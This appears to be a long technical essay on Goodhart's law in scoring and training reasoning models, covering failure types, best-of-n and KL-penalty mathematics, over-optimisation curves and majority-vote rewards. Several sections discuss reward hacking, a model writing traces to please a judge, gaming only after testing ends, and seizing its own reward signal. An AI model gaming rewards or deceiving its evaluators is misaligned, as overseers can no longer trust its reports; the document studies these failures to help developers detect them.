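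A developer can recognise regressional failure by having a second judge, whose errors are independent of the first judge's, regrade the selected answers. The answers' average grade will drop, but they will still be better than average.

The remedy is to judge answers by their expected quality instead of their raw score. Demski and Garrabrant recommend a Bayes estimate, which pulls scores towards typical values, and pulls noisier scores further. If the noise is normally distributed, this changes the ranking across task types but not within a single type. An answer of the noisier type would need a score of 7.5 to match a score of 3 on the cleaner type.

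The correction can also help within one task type if the noise has a known pattern. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, quality has a variance of 1, and the score is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low. An answer scoring −8 then almost certainly has a quality of 2, so it is better than an answer scoring 11, whose quality is almost certainly 1. They warn that Bayes estimates are often too hard to compute and are only as trustworthy as their assumptions. Reducing the noise is simpler. Averaging four independent grades cuts the noise variance from 4 to 1, which would make the noisier task type as reliable as the cleaner one.

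Under the normal model, a higher score always predicts higher quality. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that regressional failure alone cannot explain why the gold score eventually fell in their results, unless the noise breaks the model's assumptions. Pooling tasks can break these assumptions. If the noise on the second task type has a variance of 24, a score of 2 in the mixed data predicts a quality of 0.62, but a score of 4 predicts only 0.31, because about 92% of the answers scoring 4 are from the noisier type. Within each type, higher scores still predict higher quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are relatively common, can make optimisation harmful even without pooling.

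### Extremal failure: leaving the familiar range

A relationship that holds for ordinary outputs may break down for extreme ones. In an invented example, a model's accuracy in per cent is

accuracy = 50 + 10L − L²

where L is the length of the trace in thousands of tokens. A developer who sees only traces of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens finds that accuracy rises from 59% to 74%. A straight line fits these results well and predicts 95% accuracy at 8,000 tokens. The true figure is 66%, and at 12,000 tokens it is 26%.

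Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. The relationship was always curved, but the curve was hard to see in the range the developer observed. They distinguish this from a change in regime, where the relationship itself changes beyond some point. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A limit on output tokens can cause a similar break in reasoning scores by cutting off long traces.

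Real accuracy curves can have the same shape as the invented one. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted models' answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups, then fell to 62.2% in the ninth and 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which usually writes long traces, was still 84.4% accurate in the longest group, a few points below its peak. The turning point can also depend on the task. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), extra thinking began to do harm at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones.

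Harder questions may partly explain DeepSeek-R1's decline. *ThinknCheck* (2026) gives the same warning about a small fact-checking model whose accuracy was highest at medium lengths. But difficulty does not explain the whole pattern, because He and colleagues found a similar decline on partly solvable questions after allowing for each question's usual length.

In extremal failure, quality rises with the score up to a point, then levels off or falls while the score keeps rising. Tests under weak optimisation can miss this. Developers therefore need to measure quality on outputs as extreme as those that optimisation will produce, and limit optimisation to the range they have tested.

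Quantilization, a method that Demski and Garrabrant discuss, sets such a limit. The developer starts with a trusted distribution of outputs on which the score's average error is at most c, then picks at random from the top-scoring fraction f instead of taking the highest-scoring output. The score then overestimates quality by at most c/f on average, because in the worst case all the error falls within that fraction. If c is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, picking from the top 10% limits the average overestimate to 0.2. Picking from the top 1% gives a limit of 2, which is useless because no overestimate on that scale can exceed 1. The developer must also find a trusted distribution and estimate the score's average error on it, and Demski and Garrabrant offer no general way to do either.

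### Causal failure: copying the signs of good reasoning

A score can go with quality because something else produces both. Gao and colleagues give the example of informative answers, which tend to be both longer and better:

length ← informativeness → quality

If length correlates with quality in ordinary answers, choosing the longer of two may work, because the longer one is probably more informative. But length doesn't cause the quality, so padding an answer without adding information doesn't improve it.

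Manheim and Garrabrant describe three kinds of intervention that can break such a link. The first changes a shared cause, as when a teacher trains general test-taking skills and weakens the correlation between scores on two tests. The second changes a step between quality and the score. For example, good reasoning might lead a model to check its work, and so to write "wait" more often. If the developer forces the model to check at fixed intervals, the count of "wait" no longer reflects how well it reasons. The third sets the score directly, as when a teacher alters the marks.

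Reflective text shows why this matters for reasoning scores. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. The study used a language model to find each possible answer in a trace, and counted everything after the first one as reflection. More than 90% of reflections confirmed a right answer or repeated a wrong one, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

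The models also reflected more on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. Easy questions could therefore lead to both correct answers and more reflection, making reflection look more useful than it is. Within a single hard benchmark, the relationship can reverse. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found that on AIME problems, two small models used fewer words such as "wait" and "hmm" in correct answers than in incorrect ones.

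Correlations in either direction don't show what happens when developers change how much a model reflects. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), adding "Wait" to make models continue sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, and on most problems it barely changed the answers. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that similar prompts raised accuracy at first but lowered it after a certain point. It attributes much of the early gain to greater variation among the answers rather than better reasoning. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) instead prevented models from writing reflective words, which shortened the reasoning while keeping performance acceptable.

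Reflective text can still be valuable in training data. Kang and colleagues built six training sets with the same number of tokens by cutting correct traces at each possible answer from the first to the sixth. Two models were about four percentage points more accurate when trained on the traces with the most reflection than on those with the least. Almost all of the gain came from better first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer traces exposed the models to more ways of solving each problem. Adding reflection to a finished trace is a different intervention from adding it to training data, so the two need separate tests.

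In causal failure, the score correlates with quality in unaltered outputs, but raising the score directly doesn't improve quality. A randomised experiment can reveal this by adding the feature the score measures to some answers and not to others. If the feature has no effect on quality, developers can still use it to choose among unaltered outputs, or they can reward whatever does cause quality. Choosing by the feature is hard to sustain in reinforcement learning. Each step starts by comparing answers the model wrote on its own, but over many steps the model can learn to produce the rewarded feature without the quality.

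### Adversarial failure and flaws found by training

In Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant, an agent's goals differ from those of the person using the score. The agent may already have its own goal and exploit a measure it knows about, or a reward attached to the measure may create the incentive to exploit it. They call the second case the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

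Gao and colleagues define the adversarial variant as active manipulation of the proxy by the model. They did not expect it in their 2022 experiments because the models were too weak, but they warned that more capable models might do it. For example, a model that recognised that a judge would read its trace could write one to please the judge while reaching the answer in another way. Meta's use of an experimental version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena resembles deliberate gaming by a company, because a company that wants a high ranking has a reason to submit whichever version voters like best.

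Training can exploit a score without any such plan. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The reward depended only on the length of the response and how many citations and legal terms it contained. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%.

Most of the decline came from missing answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but the 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers. The prompt asked for the answer at the end of the response, which was limited to 256 tokens. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit, so responses grew to the limit and often had no room left for an answer.

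Sahoo and Shenk also offer a proof that never answering is the best strategy under this kind of reward. The proof assumes that responses with an answer are shorter or plainer than those without one. If adding an answer left the citations, legal terms and length unchanged, the reward would not change either. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out of space, and that a test with a higher length limit would settle this.

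Whether this failure counts as adversarial depends on whether the model is an agent with a goal of its own. It arguably does count, because training rewarded the model for scoring well on a flawed measure and the model changed its behaviour to raise its score, much like the cobra breeders. Demski and Garrabrant add that a search through enough possible strategies will eventually include some that are themselves adversarial. But Sahoo and Shenk's results don't require the model to have known how the reward worked or to have wanted anything. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as a shift towards outputs that raise the proxy and lower the true reward, which doesn't require intent. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) also distinguishes between exploitation that emerges from optimisation and exploitation that adversarial inputs provoke.

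A flaw that training merely finds is better classed as causal or extremal, with the adversarial label kept for an agent that acts on knowledge of the measure. The two cases need different tests. Sahoo and Shenk could see their failure by checking ordinary test answers, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that an adversary may wait until testing is over before it manipulates anything. A sign of deliberate gaming is that behaviour changes depending on whether the agent believes the measure is in use.

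The remedies differ too. Sahoo and Shenk propose rewarding correct answers, asking for the answer first and capping the reward for length. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, while the trained model's responses averaged about 1.0, so they estimate that the reward for a correct answer would have to outweigh a gap of about two points. A developer facing a deliberate adversary also needs to change the adversary's incentives or use checks the adversary cannot predict.

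### Does the taxonomy hold up?

The most basic criticism is that regressional failure isn't an example of Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online critique, argues that an imperfect measure is still a good measure if it is equally imperfect at high values. The formula for expected quality supports this, since on a single task type the same formula applies at every score. However, the correlation between score and quality weakens among answers selected for high scores. When quality and noise both have a variance of 1, it is 0.71 across all answers but only about 0.31 among those scoring above 3.

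*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies failures by what happens to the goal as the threshold for the score rises without limit. In the benign case, the correlation between score and goal disappears, but the goal still rises to its maximum. In the weak case, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. This classification avoids arguments about mechanisms and shows how bad the outcome will be, but it doesn't identify what a developer should fix.

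The same online critique faults the adversarial variant for being too broad and for being defined by agents, while the others are mostly defined by statistics. In a reply, Manheim agrees that this variant was less clear and needed more work. He argues that when several agents are involved, conflicting goals or poor coordination cause failures that could also happen with one agent. On this view, the adversarial variant differs from the other three in identifying who caused a failure rather than how it happened.

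Research on people who respond to decision rules also links the adversarial and causal variants. An applicant who learns how a bank scores loans may become more creditworthy or only appear to. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) shows that the difference between improvement and gaming is causal, and proves that anyone who succeeds in encouraging improvement must have solved a causal inference problem.

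Other boundaries are blurred too. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both extremal and causal failure, and describe causal failure as a generalisation of regressional failure. Demski and Garrabrant consider an AI system that takes control of its own reward signal, and say this might be extremal, causal or a fifth type. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) studies models that promise to read files one at a time but may read them in a batch. A reward based only on the text is the same in both cases, because the promise reads the same. The paper calls this regressional, but rewarding the promise instead of the behaviour fits causal failure better.

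Mateusz's later scheme, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, tries to remove the overlap by classifying failures according to what the developer got wrong. The error can be about which variables affect which, the shape of those effects, or the distribution of random influences. These correspond roughly to causal, extremal and regressional failure. The scheme also separates cases where the developer's understanding was wrong from the start, became outdated, or broke down because of the developer's own intervention. Adversaries don't need their own category because they are one of the things that can make a correct understanding outdated.

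Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together, as Sahoo and Shenk's legal model illustrates. The reward for length led to extremal failure when responses reached the token limit. The reward for citations and legal terms risked causal failure, because a model can add them without improving its analysis. Developers who treated the collapse as a single kind of failure would miss one of these problems, but they could test for each. Running the trained model with a higher token limit would show how much accuracy was lost to cut-off answers. Asking the original model to add more citations, with enough room to finish, would show whether citations improve its answers.

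## How much optimisation a score can bear

Choosing the higher-scoring of two answers usually helps, even if the score is flawed, but choosing the highest-scoring of a thousand may help more, add nothing or do harm. The outcome depends mainly on how large the score's errors can get and whether the largest errors tend to occur on bad answers.

### The mathematics of best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection is the easiest kind of optimisation to analyse. Rank every answer the model could write to a question by its score, and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The best of n answers falls below position u only if all n answers do, which has probability uⁿ. Selection therefore makes an answer at position u likelier by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, for which log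 u averages −1/n:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 256 this gives about 4.55 nats, only 2.7 more than for n = 16.

The derivation assumes that the model almost never writes the same answer twice. Gao and colleagues treat the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the score favours one of them. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases. The formula works well for long reasoning traces, which rarely repeat word for word, but it overstates the optimisation pressure when the model writes only a short answer, such as a multiple-choice letter.

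### The curves for quality against pressure

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as this divergence grows. In place of human judgement, they used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

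They set d = √KL and fitted a separate curve for the gain in gold score under each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the losses build up. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning gain peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

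The best-of-n formula was chosen using only results up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so a language model could be optimised against them further before the gold score peaked. Increasing the size of the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL divergence at which this peak occurred. In these experiments, the limit depended much more on the quality of the score than on the size of the model being optimised.

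### One stopping point for two task types

Suppose α is 1 for both mathematics and law, but β is 0.2 for mathematics and 0.4 for law. With these invented numbers, best-of-n selection gives the following gains.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in mathematics | Gain in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
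| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 1.22 | 0.31 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

The gain in mathematics peaks at d = 2.5, or n of about 1,400. The gain in law peaks at d = 1.25, or n of about 12, and falls to zero by d = 2.5. A developer who tuned n on mathematics would therefore generate 1,400 answers to a legal question and select one no better than the first. Tuning n on law instead would give up a quarter of the possible gain in mathematics.

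No single stopping point suits both task types. For an equal mix, the best compromise is n of about 43, which keeps 89% of the gain from setting n separately for each type. But finding that compromise requires knowing both curves, and a developer who knows both can use the separate settings instead.

With reinforcement learning, the position of the peak can be even more sensitive to β. With α = 1, raising β from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the peak from about 20 nats to 7.4. Gao and colleagues fitted their curves to a broad mixture of instructions, so their results don't show how much β varies between real task types.

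### How the curves have held up

The main weakness of the design is that it uses a gold model in place of a person. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may share errors, and that people sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to do what they wanted. Their experiment leaves out this second source of over-optimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It measures quality by how often GPT-4 prefers the trained model's answers to human-written ones, so the gold measure is still an AI model. The curve fits well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length, a known spurious pattern, did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

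Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached with n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that rule explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A rule based on log M explained 99.0%, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%.

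Aouad and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the gain, assuming that answers have independent, normally distributed qualities:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. They conclude that K should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If this holds separately for each task type, with the same p, a developer with 300,000 comparisons in mathematics and 3,000 in law should allow about a third less divergence in law than in mathematics.

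This limit explains why gains stop but not why quality falls. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of quality given the comparisons, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers expected quality. Quality must therefore fall because real reward models are not ideal estimates. Aouad and colleagues leave for future work tests with human preferences and with actual training of the language model.

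### Tails of the error

The formal results on Goodhart's law use the model score = quality + error to describe what happens to quality among answers that score above a rising threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume, except in a worst-case example, that quality and error are independent. Under this assumption, the outcome depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

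| Distribution of the error | Distribution of quality | Effect of raising the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Quality keeps rising, though its correlation with the score slowly fades |
| Exponential | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Quality rises, then levels off |
| Power law | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Quality rises, then falls back to the average for unselected answers |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than the error | The score remains an excellent guide |

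El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring answers is near zero, and strong when it is negative. The correlation can turn negative when errors follow a power law, because an error that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by a wide margin, and the margin grows with the threshold. Suppose the error's probability density falls with the fourth power of its size, and the threshold score is 10. An answer of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and those that pass score 15 on average. An answer of quality 1 needs an error of only 9, and those that pass average 14.5, so the worse answers among those accepted have higher scores on average.

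El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough warning about how selective to be from the thick-tailed cases. If score and quality have a correlation of ρ, keeping a smaller fraction of the answers than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This threshold is about half for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for a correlation of 0.99. Best-of-16 selection, which is roughly like keeping the top sixteenth, would need a correlation of about 0.998 to meet it. The warning is far too strict if errors are normally distributed, but we can't tell from an overall correlation which kind of tail the errors have.

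One simulation drew 100,000 settings for a recommendation algorithm and scored them with a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. The measure correlated at 0.8 with the true goal, but the setting with the highest measure scored only 986 on that goal, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

### When errors depend on quality

A fluent but wrong argument may earn a larger error than a clumsy wrong one, so independence is a doubtful assumption for reasoning scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped it in two cases. In the first, quality and error are both normally distributed and quality varies more than the error. If quality has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, then for a high threshold m

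average quality ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With a = 2 and b = 1, quality rises by 0.67 for each point added to the threshold if the two are independent, by 0.63 if c is 0.5, and by 0.75 if c is −0.5. The dependence changes the rate, but quality still rises without limit, which is the benign form of Goodhart's law.

In the second case, the error has a heavy tail, and large errors occur mostly when quality is low. Average quality then falls towards its minimum, which is how Majka and El-Mhamdi define the strong form. A lighter tail makes quality fall faster here, the opposite of what we would expect if error and quality were independent. Doubling a high threshold cuts average quality to a quarter if the error's density falls with the third power of its size, but to a sixteenth if it falls with the fifth. A developer therefore needs to know which answers receive the large errors as well as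 how common those errors are.

All of these results describe what happens as a threshold rises without limit. Many reasoning scores have a maximum, such as 100% confidence or full marks from a judge, so the most extreme cases cannot occur. Best-of-16 selection depends less on behaviour in the limit than on behaviour at moderately high scores, which a developer can measure directly.

### Scores that leave something out

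A score can also do harm without any random error, by omitting something that matters. In the forthcoming philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines when this happens, using a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, a situation has several features, each with a minimum value, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The score depends on only some of the features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimisation converges to the highest possible score, it drives every omitted feature to its minimum. Otherwise, reducing an omitted feature further would free resources to raise the score.

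The result alone does not show that maximising the score is harmful, because the omitted features may not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a technical condition called compactness. Neth objects that this condition guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough. Neth's other objection is that it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although maximising a proxy can clearly do harm even when such a limit exists.

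Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every best possible situation, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the score then misses the best outcome.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every situation in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the score then eventually makes things worse than they were at the start.

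One of his examples shows the difference. True value is x + y, the score counts only x, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best outcome is x = y = 3.32, worth 6.64. Maximising the score leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, worth 4.25. This is a loss for someone who starts at x = y = 3, worth 6, but a small gain for someone who starts at x = y = 2, worth 4. Minimal Balance holds in both cases, but Actual Balance holds only in the first.

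The argument fits language models best when an answer has limited space. In Sahoo and Shenk's legal model, for example, the text that earned the reward often left no room for an answer. With a generous token limit, more citations would not necessarily have displaced anything, and the theorem would not apply. The theorem also assumes a continuous score that rises with every feature it covers, which rules out a simple right-or-wrong reward. Neth stresses that the result concerns the long run and can't be used to predict how soon quality will fall. Training that stops well short of the maximum score may still help.

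### KL penalties

The usual way to limit pressure in reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty from the reward, so that training maximises

average score − λ × KL

where λ is the weight of the penalty. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(score/λ). If one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of 2.7 when λ is 1, and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. The factor is the same in mathematics and law, even if a one-point difference means much less in law.

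Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had no measurable advantage over stopping training earlier. In their experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

A penalty also slows learning. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement and that the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 don't use one. For TMax, a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-workers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. Lambert considers rewards from automatic checks much less prone to over-optimisation than those from learned reward models, which makes a penalty less necessary.

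Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. A model can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, while its true quality stays about the same as before training.

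Suppose that the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. If training makes such answers occur once in a thousand, the average score rises by at least 1 point, with a divergence of only about 0.013 nats. Making errors above a million that common raises the average by at least 1,000 points, with a divergence of about 0.034 nats. By comparison, choosing the better of two answers produces a divergence of 0.19 nats. The divergence penalty grows only with the logarithm of how rare the error was, while the score grows with the error itself. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, making errors above 1,000 occur once in a thousand answers would require a divergence of about 500 nats.

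Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty raises quality without limit if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. They tested two reward models, mostly by examining the scores of tens of thousands of texts, and found the scores consistent with light tails. A search for texts with unusually high scores also found nothing that would let a model gain much reward for little divergence. But they think error and quality are probably not independent in practice, and future rewards could be heavy-tailed.

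They note that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. Bounding the reward doesn't make a KL penalty sufficient, though. Suppose a spurious pattern earns full marks and already appears in 1% of answers. Making it appear in every answer requires a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, roughly the same as best-of-256 selection. A divergence limit that allows useful learning may well allow this too.

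### Early stopping

Neth discusses a strategy he calls "chill optimization", in which the developer stops optimising when true quality starts to fall and then looks for a better proxy. The developer doesn't need to know how good the outputs are, only whether they are getting better or worse. Even this can be hard to tell, because harm may appear late or have another cause. The score itself doesn't help, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

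The developer therefore needs a separate measure of quality, and most of the effort of early stopping goes into that measure. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 78% with reasonable confidence takes about 3,300 graded answers at each of the two points compared, and the same again for every other task type.

Near the peak, small errors in d matter little. On the best-of-n curve, overshooting the best value of d by 20% loses only 4% of the gain. In the invented legal example, that overshoot means using n = 25 instead of 12.

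For best-of-n selection, the developer can also estimate the whole curve from one set of graded answers. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* ranks the answers by score and weights each by the chance that it would have the highest score in a random subset of size n. With four answers and n = 2, the weights from lowest to highest score are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The weighted average of the quality grades is the expected quality of best-of-2 selection. The developer can reuse the same grades for other values of n by changing the weights.

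This shortcut doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because each version of the model writes new answers. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation, it could typically reach about 10 nats before quality began to fall. That figure is a useful guide to scale, but it can't be assumed safe for another score or task.

A developer can also optimise in rounds, collecting new human judgements and retraining the reward model between them. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same distance d into k rounds would add β × d × log k to the final gain. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 3, four rounds would roughly double the gain, from 1.7 to 3.3. They assume that α and β stay constant across rounds and that the distances add up, and they expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short.

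### Choosing at random among good answers

Quantilization picks at random from the top-scoring answers, so picking from the top 10% makes any single answer at most 10 times as likely as before. Best-of-19 selection chooses answers of the same average rank, the 95th percentile, but can make the highest-scoring ones up to 19 times as likely. The upper limit on the average overestimate is therefore almost twice as high for best-of-19.

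KL divergence gives the opposite impression, at 2.3 nats for the random choice and 2.0 for best-of-19, because it measures the average change in probability rather than the largest. A developer who compared the methods by KL divergence alone would choose best-of-19, which protects less against rare, extreme errors.

A developer who picks at random from the top-scoring answers will sometimes pass over the best one. If scores are normally distributed, picking at random from the top two of 20 answers gives up about 12% of the gain in score from always taking the top one. If the errors are also normal and independent of quality, it gives up about 12% of the gain in quality too, with no offsetting benefit.

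Choosing at random among the answers that score above a threshold helps only if the threshold keeps a large enough fraction of them. Kwa and colleagues found that when the score's errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the chosen answers returns to that of unselected answers as the threshold rises. The right fraction to keep depends on how large the score's errors are for that type of task.

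## Training on a model's own confidence and agreement

Gao and colleagues optimised language models against reward models that stayed fixed throughout each run. A developer with no reward model and no answer key can instead reward a language model for outputs it is confident in or answers it gives often. This reward changes as the model trains, because an update that makes the model more confident in an answer also raises the future reward for that answer.

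### Rewards that need no answer key

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested five rewards of this kind in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* In the formulas below, T is the number of tokens in the output, pₜ is the model's predicted distribution for token t, and pₜ(yₜ) is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote.

| Reward | Formula | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
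| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ) | Predictions far from uniform |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(pₜ) | Predictions concentrated on a few tokens |
| Sequence probability | p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × p_T(y_T) | An output that is likely as a whole |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σ log pₜ(yₜ) | An output whose tokens are likely on average |
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer matches the most frequent of N sampled answers, otherwise 0 | Agreement with the other samples |

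U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If the model had only two tokens to choose from and gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, self-certainty would be 0.51 and the entropy reward would be −0.33. With equal probabilities, the rewards would be 0 and −0.69, so both are higher when the prediction is more lopsided.

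The first four rewards are based on the assumption that outputs the model is more confident in are more often correct, and majority vote on the assumption that more common answers are. The first assumption is doubtful, since the correlation between confidence and accuracy can change sign from one benchmark to another. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined the second by sampling 64 answers from Qwen2.5-3B to each MATH-500 question. Very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, but answers of middling frequency could be either. When the samples are widely split, one of these middling answers can win the vote.

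Drawing more samples from a model doesn't expose a misconception that all the samples share. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that rewards become more prone to miscalibration and correlated errors as they depend less on independent evidence. Majority voting also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, so it doesn't extend easily to essays or legal advice.

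### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues proved that majority-vote training, under certain assumptions, makes the model ever more certain of the answer it already gives most often. They consider a single question and the KL-penalised objective from the previous section, writing β for the penalty weight λ. A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, so the ideal solution multiplies the probability of each output with the majority answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the majority answer has probability p before the update, its probability afterwards is

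p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a majority answer that starts with a probability of 0.40 rises to about 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three updates. The formula doesn't take correctness into account, so if the majority answer is wrong, a correct answer that starts at 0.35 falls to about 0.21, 0.10 and 0.04.

A real update covers only part of the distance to the ideal solution. The theorem states that p still converges to 1 if two assumptions hold:

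- Stable majority: the most frequent answer stays the same throughout training.
- Effective learning: each update raises p, and covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal value.

The short statement of the theorem asks only that p rise each time. Ever smaller rises could stop short of 1, however, so the proof relies on the fixed fraction. If every update covers a fraction η of the distance, the probability left on other answers eventually shrinks at each update by a factor of

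1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β))

With β = 1 and η = 0.1 this is about 0.94, so the remaining probability halves roughly every 11 updates.

The stability assumption depends on how many samples are in the vote. He, Zuo and colleagues tested it on four problems with 1,024 samples each. The majority answer never changed, and its probability rose from 7–15% to more than 98% within 50 steps. Their ordinary training runs drew only eight samples. If the two leading answers have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35 and the rest are scattered, the second answer wins about 44% of eight-sample votes but only about 3% of 1,024-sample votes. Chance can therefore decide which answer training reinforces first when the leading answers are close.

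The theorem also shows that training does not change the relative probabilities of outputs that reach the majority answer. A trace that reaches that answer by valid steps gains no advantage over one that reaches it by a guess, so this reward does not select for sound reasoning even when the majority answer is correct.

He, Zuo and colleagues give a full proof only for majority voting. They sketch a proof for the entropy and probability rewards, and say that self-certainty needs separate analysis because a more probable output doesn't always have higher self-certainty. Their default training runs also had no KL penalty, so the theorem describes an idealised version of the experiments.

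### Why accuracy can rise at first

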